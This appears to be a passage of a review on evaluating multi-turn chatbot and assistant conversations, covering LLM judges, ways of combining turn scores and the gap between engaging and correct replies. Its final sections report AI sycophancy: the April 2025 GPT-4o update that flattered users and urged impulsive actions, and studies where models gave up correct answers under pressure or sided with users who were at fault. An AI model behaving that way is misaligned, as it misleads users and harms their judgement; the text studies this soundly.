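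Other reruns found smaller falls. Li and colleagues, who used all six of the original tasks, measured drops between 0.14 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.22 for Qwen3-14B on a 0-to-1 scale. Grok 4.5 scored best on complete instructions but did not lose the least. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, split 750 multi-step factual questions across several messages. Ten models lost 17% on average when they answered from memory. With document search, they lost about 12% when the search used all the user's messages so far and 16% when it used only the latest one.

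So the problem persisted in 2026, though it has nearly disappeared for some models in programming. None of these reruns included the flagship models from the last months of the year.

### Tests with more natural conversations

*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real patients' questions and follow-ups. An LLM judge gave GPT-5's first answers an average of 75.2 out of 100 and its answers to the first follow-up 59.0. GPT-4o's average fell from 58.2 to 50.2. These conversations are more natural than split instructions, but the comparison is weaker because follow-up questions may be harder, and there is no single-message version of the same question to rule that out.

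*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) checks assistants for undesirable habits such as flattery, both in replies to opening messages and in replies throughout real conversations. Grok 4.7 did best in the longer conversations but still failed 20.1% of the checks. The rankings of 15 models on the two tests had a Spearman correlation of 0.73, so results on opening messages predict results in longer conversations fairly well but not perfectly. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, ranked sixth on opening messages but fourteenth in longer conversations.

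The MultiChallenge benchmark focuses on faults that depend on earlier turns in the conversation. It tests whether an assistant follows earlier instructions, uses details the user mentioned earlier, stays consistent with its own replies and keeps track of successive versions of a text. *MultiChallenge Update*, by Gupta and Siegel, describes rewriting about 54 tasks to make them less ambiguous and switching to Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge because it agreed better with human ratings.

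All three of these tests rely on an LLM judge, so a fault that the judge overlooks doesn't lower the score.

### Whether judges notice

A scorer that is given the context may still use it badly. ADEM, for example, gave high scores to replies that merely repeated the context. LLM judges are far more capable, but researchers have mostly tested them on single replies. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares its benchmark with eight earlier ones, and only one of those uses multi-turn conversations.

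RankJudge shows a judge two conversations about the same document. One contains a single planted flaw in one turn, and the other should have none. There are seven kinds of flaw:

- contradicting an earlier reply
- forgetting an earlier instruction
- evading the question
- burying the answer in a muddle
- inventing an answer that the document doesn't contain
- refusing a question that the document does answer
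- guessing at an ambiguous question when the assistant should ask what the user means

GPT-5.5 wrote the two conversations separately, so the judge can't find the flaw by looking for the passage that differs. The clean conversation also gives the assistant a chance to make the same mistake. For example, if the flawed assistant invents an answer, the user in the clean conversation also asks something the document doesn't cover, but the assistant admits it doesn't know. Further automatic checks removed pairs in which the flaw was missing, in the wrong turn or not the only one. To get credit, a judge has to pick the better conversation, identify the flawed turn and name the kind of flaw.

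Tang and colleagues rated 21 judges with the Bradley–Terry model, treating each pair of conversations as an opponent that a judge beats by judging it correctly. Judges and pairs are rated on the same scale, and a judge rated 400 points above a pair has 10 to 1 odds of being right about it.

The guesses at ambiguous questions were the hardest to catch, with a median rating of 1525, and muddled answers came next at 1475. Invented answers and needless refusals were the easiest, at 849. For pairs with these median ratings, the scale implies roughly the following success rates:

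| Judge | Rating | Guess at an ambiguous question | Invented answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1959 | 92% | over 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1510 | 48% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 762 | 1% | 38% |

These rates don't show how often judges prefer the wrong conversation, because a judge that picks the right one but mislabels the flaw gets no credit. Weak judges often mislabeled flaws, and called far too many of them evasion. When Tang and colleagues stopped requiring the label, the gaps between judges narrowed, but the judges' ranking barely changed. The ratings also leave out pairs that all the judges got right or all got wrong, along with the hardest 5% of the rest.

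The judges' ranking also depended on which model wrote the conversations. GPT-5.5 ranked second on conversations it had written and seventh on those Claude Opus 4.7 had written. Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh on GPT-5.5's conversations to third on its own. The order of the other 19 judges hardly changed. None of four revised prompts, including one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, brought Opus 4.7 up to the level of its predecessor, Opus 4.6.

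RankJudge only partly tests whether judges use the context. Catching a contradiction or a forgotten instruction requires the earlier turns, but a judge could often catch an invented answer or a needless refusal from the document and one exchange. Contradictions and forgotten instructions were of middling difficulty, so there is no sign that judges are especially bad at catching them. Hiding the earlier turns and measuring how far each judge's success fell would show how much those turns contribute.

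It is less clear how well people would do. Tang and colleagues inspected 120 pairs themselves and found 17 that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, mostly among those hardest for the judges. But they checked whether each pair matched its intended label, which is easier than finding an unknown flaw. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), one of the researchers compared replies from multi-turn chats and agreed with an LLM judge on quality in 74 of 80 cases. This agreement is high, but it comes from one person, and the two would also agree if both missed a contradiction.

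Judges can also rate each conversation separately from 1 to 10, which is closer to how a scalar score works in practice. When Tang and colleagues tried this on 100 pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the clean conversations more than 4 points higher on average than the flawed ones. For the three weakest judges, the difference was less than 1 point.

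## Why turn scores do not add up to a conversation score

A single flawed turn can lower a judge's score for a whole conversation by several points out of 10, as in RankJudge. An average of turn scores falls much less, by only 0.9 if one reply in ten drops from a 10 to a 1.

Averaging is still a common way to get from ratings of separate replies to a score for the conversation, and developers who average a reward over turns in training rely on it too. If an assistant's n replies have the ratings s₁ to sₙ, the conversation's score is

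S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ, where every weight w is 1/n

This assumes that each turn contributes a fixed amount whatever the other turns contain. Suppose a traveller asks an assistant which train to take and then which platform it leaves from, and afterwards rates the whole exchange from 1 to 5:

| | Right platform | Wrong platform |
|---|---|---|
| Right train | 5 | 3 |
| Wrong train | 1 | 1 |

Getting the platform right adds 2 points if the train is right and nothing if the train is wrong. A sum gives the platform one fixed value, so it can't reproduce both rows. Weighting the two replies unequally doesn't help, because the value of the second still doesn't depend on the first.

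A rater who sees the context might mark the second reply down because the train was wrong, in which case the turn ratings already include some of this dependence. But the rater can only take earlier turns into account. Someone rating a clarifying question as it is asked can't know whether the assistant will use the answer well.

The difficulty is in calculating a conversation's score from separate ratings of its turns. The example is not an argument against scoring a conversation with one number, because the traveller's own ratings are single numbers.

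### Counting turns or counting conversations

The rule for combining turns can also change which system wins. Suppose raters compare systems A and B turn by turn in three conversations of six turns each, and A wins 4, 4 and 0 turns. A loses on total turns, with 8 of 18, or 44%. But it wins most of the turns in two of the three conversations, so it wins under a winner-takes-all rule for each conversation.

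Smith and colleagues also tried a rule in between. If A wins x turns of a conversation and B wins y, A's score for that conversation is x² / (x² + y²). In this example, A would score 0.8, 0.8 and 0 in the three conversations, for an average of 53%, a narrow win.

They applied these rules to comparisons between BlenderBot3B, a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters, and related models. With the opening turn excluded, BlenderBot3B won 82% of turns and 93% of conversations against a version without special training on dialogue. Against a much smaller version, it won 52% of turns and 49% of conversations. The nominal winner of this second comparison depended on whether turns or conversations were counted, although neither figure is clearly different from an even split.

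The jump from 82% to 93% comes mostly from counting wins by conversation instead of by turn. A system with an independent 82% chance of winning each of five turns will win at least three 96% of the time. The higher figure therefore doesn't mean that raters saw a bigger difference in quality. Counting conversations also leaves only a fifth as many results to analyse, and Smith and colleagues returned to separate turns when they estimated how many hours of rating each method needs.

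### Five ways of rating the same chatbots

The main experiment by Smith and colleagues compared the four rating formats described earlier and added a fifth, in which readers compare conversations that each chatbot held with itself. In the other formats, crowdworkers played an assigned persona. BlenderBot3B appeared in all three pairs:

- In the length pair, its opponent was the same model without a rule that made every reply at least 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) long.
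- In the size pair, the opponent had 90 million parameters.
- In the fine-tuning pair, the opponent was the same size but had learned only from Reddit text, without the further training on dialogue.

Smith and colleagues expected BlenderBot3B to be the better chatbot in each comparison, and considered a method more sensitive the more often it favoured BlenderBot3B. The table shows how often the methods did so when the question was which chatbot raters would prefer for a long conversation.

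| Method | Length pair | Size pair | Fine-tuning pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-level comparison, share of all turns | 63% | 48% | 80% |
| Turn-level comparison, share of conversations won, without the first turn | 74% | 49% | 93% |
| Conversation-level comparison, chats with people | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| Conversation-level comparison, chatbots talking to themselves | 82% | 55% | 66% |
| Turn-level marks, one system at a time | 55% | 59% | 64% |
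| Conversation-level Likert ratings, one system at a time | 58% | 60% | 71% |

For the last two rows, Smith and colleagues drew ratings of each chatbot at random and counted how often BlenderBot3B's were higher.

In the fine-tuning pair, the gap between 93% at turn level and 70% at conversation level is partly due to the winner-takes-all rule. With a plain count of turns, the gap is 10 points. The gap was larger when the question was which chatbot sounded more human, with BlenderBot3B winning 81% of turns but only 54% of the comparisons between whole conversations.

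Smith and colleagues suggest that a nonsensical reply is obvious to somebody in the middle of a conversation and easier for a reader to miss. This is a conjecture, but it fits the raters' written reasons, since those who chose BlenderBot3B's replies often used words like "follows", "responds" and "contradicts". The two methods differ not only in how much text people judged but also in whether they took part in the conversation, as the turn-level raters did, or only read it, as the conversation-level raters did. Taking part may not be the whole explanation, because the Likert ratings also came from participants and gave 71%. However, those participants saw only one chatbot at a time.

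The size pair showed the opposite pattern, with 60% for the Likert ratings and about an even split for turn-level comparison. The opening turn explains part of this difference. BlenderBot3B won only 26% of the opening turns, apparently because it was less likely to answer "Hi!" with a greeting, and a plain average counts that turn as much as any other. Smith and colleagues think that small differences between similar chatbots may show up more clearly over a whole conversation. That is also a conjecture, and the evidence is weak because each chatbot had only about 60 to 70 Likert ratings per question.

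In the length pair, every method that showed two chatbots side by side favoured BlenderBot3B by at least 63%, while the methods that showed one at a time stayed below 60%. Smith and colleagues hypothesise that people notice length more when they can see both replies. If so, the side-by-side methods were more sensitive to length, which isn't necessarily the same as quality.

In a turn-level comparison, the rater's choices also create a conversation that mixes replies from both chatbots. If one chatbot tends to repeat itself, the repetition may be less noticeable than in a conversation where it wrote every reply.

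### Early and late turns

An average could also fail in a milder way if turn scores do add up but some turns count more than others. Smith and colleagues checked this with a linear regression that predicted the final Likert rating from the participant's marks for the six turns. Later turns generally had larger coefficients.

They read this as a possible recency effect, the tendency to give the latest information more weight. Psychologists find it strongest when people judge immediately, as these raters did. There is also a primacy effect, in which early information shapes the overall impression. But the regression can't show that memory is responsible, because a participant's rating of the sixth turn may already reflect irritation with the first five.

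In *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2022) had five crowdworkers rate each of 40 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. The end again mattered most, with a successful suggestion in the final turn influencing the overall rating more than earlier turns did. One rater wrote, "The system finally recommends a good movie at the very end." Raters often forgave a bad turn, and 43% of the turns they considered irrelevant came from conversations that were satisfactory overall.

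Siro and colleagues then measured how well other ratings explained the variation in overall ratings. Turn-level ratings of relevance and interest explained 58% of it. Four conversation-level ratings, such as whether the system had understood the user and completed the task, explained 83%, and adding the turn ratings raised this only to 84%. The comparison somewhat favors the conversation-level ratings. The turn ratings covered only three replies per conversation, and raters gave the conversation-level and overall ratings together, which makes them more likely to match.

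Chu, Ai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, found the opposite pattern. Turn ratings best predicted whether a user was satisfied with a conversation when early turns counted for more. In the study, 51 people at a university put their own questions to other people playing a search assistant. After each conversation, the user rated every turn and then the whole. The researchers took pairs of conversations by the same user, one satisfying and one not, and used the turn ratings to predict which was which.

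These studies differ in where the important part of the conversation falls, which may explain the disagreement. In a search, the first reply often deals with the main question. A film recommendation may succeed only at the end, and the chats with BlenderBot began with greetings. If so, position-based weights that suit one kind of conversation will not suit another.

### How well an average predicts satisfaction

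The study by Chu and colleagues is also the best evidence in favour of averaging. This is how often their predictions were right, when guessing would be right half the time:

| Who rated the turns | Plain average | Average weighted by position |
|---|---|---|
| The user | 86.6% | 87.8% |
| Outside raters | 66.5% | 68.0% |

A plain average of the user's own ratings did well, and weighting the turns improved it by only about one percentage point. Who gave the ratings mattered much more than the weighting.

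These conditions favoured averaging. The assistant typically spoke only about three times in a conversation, which left little room for turns to affect one another. Users also rated the individual turns just before the whole conversation, so they may have kept their ratings consistent. An average might do worse over twenty turns, or when the two conversations are closer in quality.

Chu and colleagues also tried a model that doesn't simply add turns up. It assumes that a user continues only while they still have patience and don't yet have what they need:

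P(continue) = p × (1 − s)

Here p is the probability that the user still has patience, and s is the probability that they are already satisfied. A patient user who is probably satisfied (p = 0.9, s = 0.8) has an 18% chance of continuing, the same as an impatient user who probably isn't satisfied (p = 0.2, s = 0.1). It is therefore hard to tell from the end of a conversation alone whether the user was satisfied or had run out of patience. The model also uses the turn ratings and the length of the replies.

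With outside raters' turn ratings, this model was right 70.1% of the time, compared with 69.6% for the best weighted average, which included some adjustments for length. With the users' own ratings, it reached 86.9%, about the same as the plain average. Allowing for how turns interact brought little improvement, at least in short searches.

### Running scores

Researchers working on telephone and customer-service systems have tried a compromise called interaction quality. Raters go through a conversation in order and, after each exchange, score the conversation so far from 1 to 5. Raters typically add a point for a good exchange and subtract one for a bad exchange, with exceptions such as when a conversation obviously collapses (Higgins, Widdows and colleagues, 2021, *Actionable Conversational Quality Indicators for Improving Task-Oriented Dialog Systems*). Researchers developed the method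 partly on calls to an automated bus-information line in Pittsburgh.

The order of the exchanges affects the final score because the scale has a top and a bottom. For example, a conversation might start at 4 on a scale that stops at 5, with each good exchange adding a point and each bad one subtracting a point. If three good exchanges come before two bad ones, the score goes 5, 5, 5, 4, 3. If the bad ones come first, it goes 3, 2, 3, 4, 5. Averaging the individual exchanges would give both conversations the same score.

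A running score helps the people who maintain a chatbot because a sudden drop shows where something went wrong. Because the score doesn't identify the fault, Higgins and colleagues added labels for particular faults, such as ignoring what the customer typed, and linked each label to possible repairs.

However, raters find it hard to keep track of a whole conversation. *Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (Bodigutla, Wang and colleagues, 2019) compared running scores for Amazon's Alexa with a simpler scheme, in which raters judged how well each response met the user's goal without keeping a running total. They could also see what the user said next, such as an annoyed repetition of the request. Eight users rated their own conversations in the same two ways.

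In a study of Alexa, ratings of separate responses had a correlation of 0.76 with the users' ratings, while running scores had a correlation of 0.36. The raters also agreed with one another far more often about separate responses. But six of the eight kinds of task needed only a single exchange, so raters often had no earlier conversation to keep track of. The study shows that people can reliably rate Alexa's responses one at a time, but not how to combine those ratings into a score for a longer conversation.

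### Participants and outside readers

Outside raters did better on a narrower task. Deriu and colleagues describe a 2013 study by Ultes and colleagues in which experts' ratings correlated with users' ratings at 0.66. They also list reasons not to treat users' ratings as the truth. Users interpret survey questions differently and sometimes forget their assigned task, and optional feedback tends to come from people whose conversations went well.

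In the search conversations, though, Chu and colleagues found that outside raters often misjudged how satisfied the user was. On a five-point scale, the median of three raters' scores matched the user's own score for 33% of whole conversations and 39% of turns. Merging the top two grades, which people often confused, raised these figures to 62% and 68%. The raters then reconsidered their scores twice, the second time after seeing one another's. They agreed with one another much more afterward, but their exact matches with users on whole conversations rose only to 36%.

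Chu and colleagues looked closely at 33 conversations where the user's and an outsider's ratings were at least two grades apart. In most of these the user was less satisfied, and users most often complained that the replies were too short to be useful. Other users found them too long, and an outsider has to guess whether a given user will mind short replies or long ones.

Turn ratings and conversation ratings are harder to compare when they come from different people. In *Joint Turn and Dialogue level User Satisfaction Estimation on Multi-Domain Conversations* (2020), experts rated the individual turns of 3,129 Alexa conversations, while the users rated each conversation as a whole. If the average of the experts' ratings differs from a user's rating, the cause could be the averaging or the difference in raters.

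### Chatbots talking to themselves

Comparing whole conversations avoids the need to combine turn scores. *ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019) proposed the version of this method that Smith and colleagues later used. Li and colleagues objected to comparing single replies because a rater who sees only one turn can't tell that a chatbot keeps repeating itself. They also found that the wording of the question affected how often readers agreed. Up to 87% gave the same answer when asked which speaker was more interesting, but only 70% did when asked which was more boring.

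Collecting conversations with people is expensive, so Li and colleagues also had each chatbot play both speakers. They tested seven chatbots, and readers ranked six of them in the same order whether the chatbots had talked to people or to themselves. The exception, a Hugging Face model, beat a simple baseline in 55% of comparisons when both had talked to people, but in only 26% when both had talked to themselves, because its self-conversations quickly broke down.

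Li and colleagues recommend such self-chats for early experiments. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020), which introduced the BlenderBot models, used self-chats to make some design choices and conversations with people for the final evaluation. The method suits small talk better than assistance. A chatbot talking to itself has no problem to solve, so self-chats don't show whether its advice works or whether it would accept a correction.

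### Evidence from modern assistants

The percentages shouldn't be applied to current assistants, although the arithmetic of combining turns is the same for any system. The BlenderBot models are far weaker than current assistants, and Smith and colleagues tested them only on six turns of small talk. Replies that plainly made no sense probably account for much of the result in the fine-tuning pair, and such replies are now rare. Current assistants also write long answers and work on tasks in which a late turn may depend on an early one, so turns may affect one another more than they did in 2022.

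More recent work has focused on rating turns better. In *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), 90 people rated 6,474 assistant turns from their own Chinese conversations about planning meals, gifts, trips and learning. Wang and colleagues argue that a few key turns may dominate a user's experience and that a score for the whole conversation dilutes them. Their argument supports looking at turns separately, but it also counts against averaging turn ratings, which dilutes key turns too. Their main experiments don't test the claim, because they predict turn ratings without comparing them with ratings of whole conversations.

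Even those turn ratings were hard to predict. LLM judges given no information about the user had Spearman correlations of 0.11 to 0.16 with the users' ratings. The correlation rose to 0.37 when the judge was given a summary of how the same user had rated other conversations and its scores were adjusted to that user's habits. All these judges used a small model, Qwen3-8B, and larger models did somewhat better in a smaller test.

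To compare assistants, Wang and colleagues replace one reply in a recorded conversation, score the new reply and stop there. This is fair in that every assistant faces the same situation, but a reply gets no credit for making the rest of the conversation easier.

In *MultiTurnRoute*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2026) present a system that chooses which of several language models should answer each turn. In one of their tests, a simulated user reads the answer and writes the next message. They point out that an answer that asks for clarification can lead to different later turns from one that completes the task at once. They also tested how much answers depend on context by removing the earlier turns. This lowered the judged quality of the answer by at least 3 points out of 10 in 58.7% of the turns they tested from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Their final measure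 of quality is still an average over the turns.

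## When engaging replies and correct replies differ

An evaluator has to decide what the ratings of separate turns should measure, as well as how to combine them. Suppose a user asks whether coughing can stop a heart attack. One assistant gives a kind, fluent answer that takes the idea seriously, and another says curtly that it is a myth. Many people would enjoy talking to the first assistant more, even though only the second is right.

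Raters can judge at least four qualities that bear on this case:

| Quality | What the rater decides |
|---|---|
| Engagingness | "How much did you enjoy talking to this user?" |
| Humanness | "Do you think this user is a bot or a human?" |
| Making sense | How often the speaker said something that did not make sense |
| Factual correctness | Whether the claims in a reply agree with a reliable source |

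*What makes a good conversation?* (See et al., 2019) asked crowdworkers the first three questions. The fourth became important later, when chatbots began to state facts. Raters can answer the first three from the conversation alone, but the fourth often requires looking something up elsewhere, so showing them more turns may not help.

### Four controls on small talk

See and colleagues wanted to know which features of a chatbot's messages affect people's ratings of a whole conversation. Their chatbot made small talk in an assigned persona, a few invented traits such as being left-handed. They varied four attributes:

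- repetition, or how often the chatbot reused its own words
- specificity, measured by how rare its words were
- relatedness, or how close its words were in meaning to the other person's last message
- question-asking, the share of its messages that contained a question mark

For the first three, they changed how the chatbot chose each word:

score(word) = log P(word) + w × f(word)

P is the probability the model assigns to the word at that point, f measures the attribute, and w sets how strongly the attribute counts. For specificity, f is a rescaled version of log(R / c), where R is the number of replies in the training data and c is the number that contain the word. Since f is 0 for the most common word and 1 for the rarest, a positive w favours rare words. For question-asking, the researchers instead trained the chatbot to follow a setting from 0 to 10 for the desired share of questions.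 The setting did not fix when the chatbot asked them.

They tested 28 versions, each with more than 100 crowdworkers. After a six-turn chat, the crowdworker answered eight questions, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. See and colleagues then adjusted the scores for harsh and lenient raters:

| Partner | Engagingness | Interestingness | Making sense | Listening | Humanness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 3.04 | 2.92 | 3.68 | 3.32 | 3.35 |
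| Chatbot without controls | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.35 | 2.47 | 1.71 |
| Less repetition | 2.82 | 2.84 | 3.58 | 3.10 | 2.40 |
| Less repetition, rarer words | 2.96 | 2.94 | 3.54 | 3.20 | 2.44 |
| Less repetition, more questions | 2.99 | 2.92 | 3.47 | 3.11 | 2.35 |

Each score is uncertain by about 0.1, so many of the differences among the last three rows could be chance, but the gain from reducing repetition is clear. Without controls, 47% of the chatbot's word pairs had already appeared in its earlier messages, compared with about 5% in conversations between people. Showing raters more of the conversation does help them notice this repetition.

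The other controls brought trade-offs. See and colleagues showed readers pairs of conversations and asked which chatbot was more interesting. Readers chose a version with rarer words over the repetition-controlled one 75.5% of the time, and a version with even rarer words 84.1% of the time. But for making sense, the repetition-controlled chatbot scored 3.58, the version with rarer words 3.54, and the version with even rarer words 3.41.

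Asking questions involved a similar trade-off. The chatbot was most engaging when 66% of its messages contained a question, but people rated it the best listener at 49%. These differences are about as large as the uncertainty, so they are only weak evidence that the best setting differs between the two qualities.

### Why the middle scored best

Specificity shows most clearly what happens at the extremes:

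| Weight on rare words | Engagingness | Making sense |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 2.41 | 3.28 |
| −4 | 2.76 | 3.52 |
| 0 | 2.82 | 3.58 |
| 4 | 2.96 | 3.54 |
| 6 | 2.91 | 3.41 |
| 8 | 2.39 | 2.87 |

See and colleagues give examples of a chatbot's replies to someone who says they are studying law. With a weight of −5, the reply is only "Oh". At 3, the chatbot replies that that sounds like fun and asks how long they have been studying. At 7, it claims to have majored in a "spiritual full time philosophy test", and at 10 it produces strings of words from several languages.

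This pattern follows from the formula. Common words fit almost any conversation, so a chatbot that favours them says little. A moderate preference for rare words makes it choose the more informative of several plausible replies. With a very large weight, it chooses rare words even when they don't fit. Scoring specificity with a single fixed weight, as PARADISE does with its costs, would miss this pattern, because adding rare words would always raise the score or always lower it.

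A moderate level is not best for every attribute. Reducing repetition well below the human level did not visibly harm engagingness. None of the relatedness settings that See and colleagues tried did better than leaving relatedness alone. When someone asked whether the chatbot often went for coffee, a moderate relatedness setting changed its answer from a remark about playing the piano to "I do, usually at starbucks," while a stronger setting produced a list of drinks.

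See and colleagues had read 100 examples themselves and judged the moderate setting less likely to ignore the user, but crowdworkers rated it a slightly worse listener. It also scored lower for making sense, 3.41 against 3.70. The team suspects that crowdworkers minded odd wording more than it did, and minded bland, unrelated replies less.

### Engaging without seeming human

The most engaging chatbot scored 2.99 for engagingness, close to people's 3.04, but 2.35 for humanness, compared with people's 3.35. On the humanness scale, 2 means "probably a bot" and 3 means "probably a human", so crowdworkers seem to have enjoyed talking to a partner they mostly took for a machine. See and colleagues conclude that a chatbot can be enjoyable without being human-like, and that evaluators should measure more than one quality.

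The near-tie on engagingness is less certain than the gap on humanness. Before the scores were adjusted for harsh and lenient raters, people scored 3.31 on engagingness and the chatbot scored 3.07. The adjustment barely changed the humanness scores. The task may also have limited how much anyone could enjoy the conversations. See and colleagues suspect that crowdworkers asked about interestingness were partly rating the task of swapping invented life stories, and the same could be true of engagingness.

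None of the eight questions was about whether the chatbot's replies were correct. There was little for it to get right in this setting, because its instructions required it to make up personal details, such as usually going to Starbucks.

### Chatbots that state facts

*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) introduced Google's Meena and two yes-or-no ratings for each reply. A reply is sensible if it is completely reasonable in context, and specific if it relates closely to what the other speaker said. "That's nice" is a sensible answer to "I love tennis", but it is not specific because it would suit many other remarks.

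To show why sensibleness is not enough, Adiwardana and colleagues built a trivial program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Crowdworkers called 70% of the program's replies sensible, against 62% for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot. But they called none of the program's replies specific, compared with 39% of DialoGPT's. DialoGPT came out ahead when the two measures were averaged, at 51% to 35%.

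Factual errors had no separate measure. Crowdworkers were supposed to mark a factually wrong reply as not making sense, but the instructions told them to judge by common sense, so they would catch absurd claims but probably miss false claims that sounded plausible. The same label also covered confusing replies.

Google's next chatbot, LaMDA, came with a separate measure. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, kept sensibleness and specificity and added interestingness, which a reply has if it is likely to catch someone's attention or is witty, unexpected or insightful. They checked facts with two further measures:

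groundedness = supported replies / replies that make claims about the world

informativeness = supported replies / all replies

A reply is supported if a known source backs up its claims. If 40 of 100 replies make claims and 30 of those replies are supported, groundedness is 75% (30 of the 40 with claims) and informativeness is 30% (30 of all 100). A chatbot could protect its groundedness by saying "That's a great idea" whenever it was unsure, but its informativeness would fall.

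An example from LaMDA shows why interesting replies need a factual check. When a user asked about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, LaMDA first drafted a reply saying that she had inspired the painter Miró. The claim is fascinating but implausible, because Miró was active from 1918 to the late 1960s and Gascoigne's first solo exhibitions came in the early 1970s. LaMDA then searched for a connection, found none, and instead told the user that Gascoigne had practised Japanese flower arrangement.

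LaMDA's groundedness reached 73.2%, well below that of crowdworkers with a search tool, but its replies were more interesting than theirs. Thoppilan and colleagues warn that poorly paid crowdworkers are a weak standard for wit. They also point out that a grounded reply can be false if its source is wrong.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

With assistants, far more people encountered the conflict between engaging and correct replies. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with or flatter users when disagreement or criticism would serve them better. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

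OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, and the weight given to each affects how the model behaves. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes favour agreeable replies, so the thumbs data probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

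The thumbs data was only part of the explanation, because the update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not say how much each change contributed.

Before the update's release, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the release process included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the users' ratings, and later called that the wrong decision.

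### Agreement and approval

Later experiments tested more directly whether people approve of sycophantic assistants. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) made four versions of GPT-5.4-mini by changing its system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before a conversation. They instructed one version to put accuracy above agreement and hold its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it, while remaining respectful. They instructed a second to be mildly sycophantic and a third to be strongly sycophantic. The fourth had no such instructions.

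All four versions answered between 53% and 54% of neutral general-knowledge questions correctly. They differed in a second test, which repeatedly challenged their answers to questions about common misconceptions. Separately, 200 people each discussed three policy proposals, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions and rated it on five-point scales. The last two columns show how far each version's ratings exceeded those of the accuracy-first version, after statistical adjustment:

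| Instructions | Correct after pressure | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | – | – |
| None | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The three lower versions got similar ratings, even though one of them kept or reached the right answer seven times as often as another. A developer who saw only the ratings would have no reason to avoid the least accurate version.

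These results don't show that people prefer false answers. The accuracy figures and the ratings come from different tasks, and a proposal for a four-day week has no correct answer for the assistant to abandon. The prompts also changed the assistant's tone, not just its readiness to agree, so participants may have disliked how the accuracy-first version disagreed rather than the disagreement itself.

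In a second study, 198 people each wrote two emails, such as a complaint about noisy neighbours, and revised them using feedback from one of the versions. Those who used the accuracy-first version added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 to 9 for the others. An LLM judge found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails. The tasks may have been too easy for better feedback to matter.

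Extra flattery didn't raise ratings in Naveed and Fain's discussions, and it lowered them in another experiment. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared replies ranging from critical to extremely sycophantic. Ratings rose as replies moved from critical to neutral or affirmative, then fell as they became more sycophantic. Even perceived warmth generally peaked at the affirmative level, where the reply supported the user but kept some balance.

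### Advice about conflicts

Sycophancy is harder to recognise when a user asks for personal advice. The Decoder gives the example of someone who had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was all right. The top-voted human answer explained that visitors to a park without bins are meant to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

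In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where users describe a dispute and ask whether they were at fault. The community had blamed the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

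In the most realistic experiment in a 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. One version treated the person's actions as justified and the other treated them as unjustified. Those who talked to the affirming version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 9% higher in quality, and their stated likelihood of using it again for similar questions was 13% higher.

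These participants judged a whole conversation that they had taken part in, about a matter they knew better than anyone. Seeing too little of the conversation therefore can't explain the higher ratings for quality. Participants described the affirming version as objective or fair about as often as the other version, so many of them apparently didn't notice the sycophancy.

The comparison is starker than the choice developers face. The second version's system prompt told it to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so the experiment compared approval with condemnation and did not test a balanced adviser. The conflicts were also deliberately ambiguous, and some participants may have been in the right. In those cases, the affirming version gave the better answer, and feeling less need to apologise was not harmful.

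The study's other experiments partly avoid that second problem. Participants imagined themselves in disputes where Reddit users had blamed the person asking, then read a single reply that either agreed with that verdict or took the participant's side. One of these experiments also varied the replies' style, from warm and informal to neutral and machine-like. The flattering replies again received 9% higher quality ratings, and style made no significant difference to how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends. A reply that agrees with people can therefore win their approval and change their judgement without a warmer tone.

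### Training for warmth

A warmer tone may make a model less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the models' replies in 1,617 real conversations between people and language models, making them warmer while keeping the same content. They trained five models on the rewritten replies and tested each model before and after training on questions with verifiable answers.

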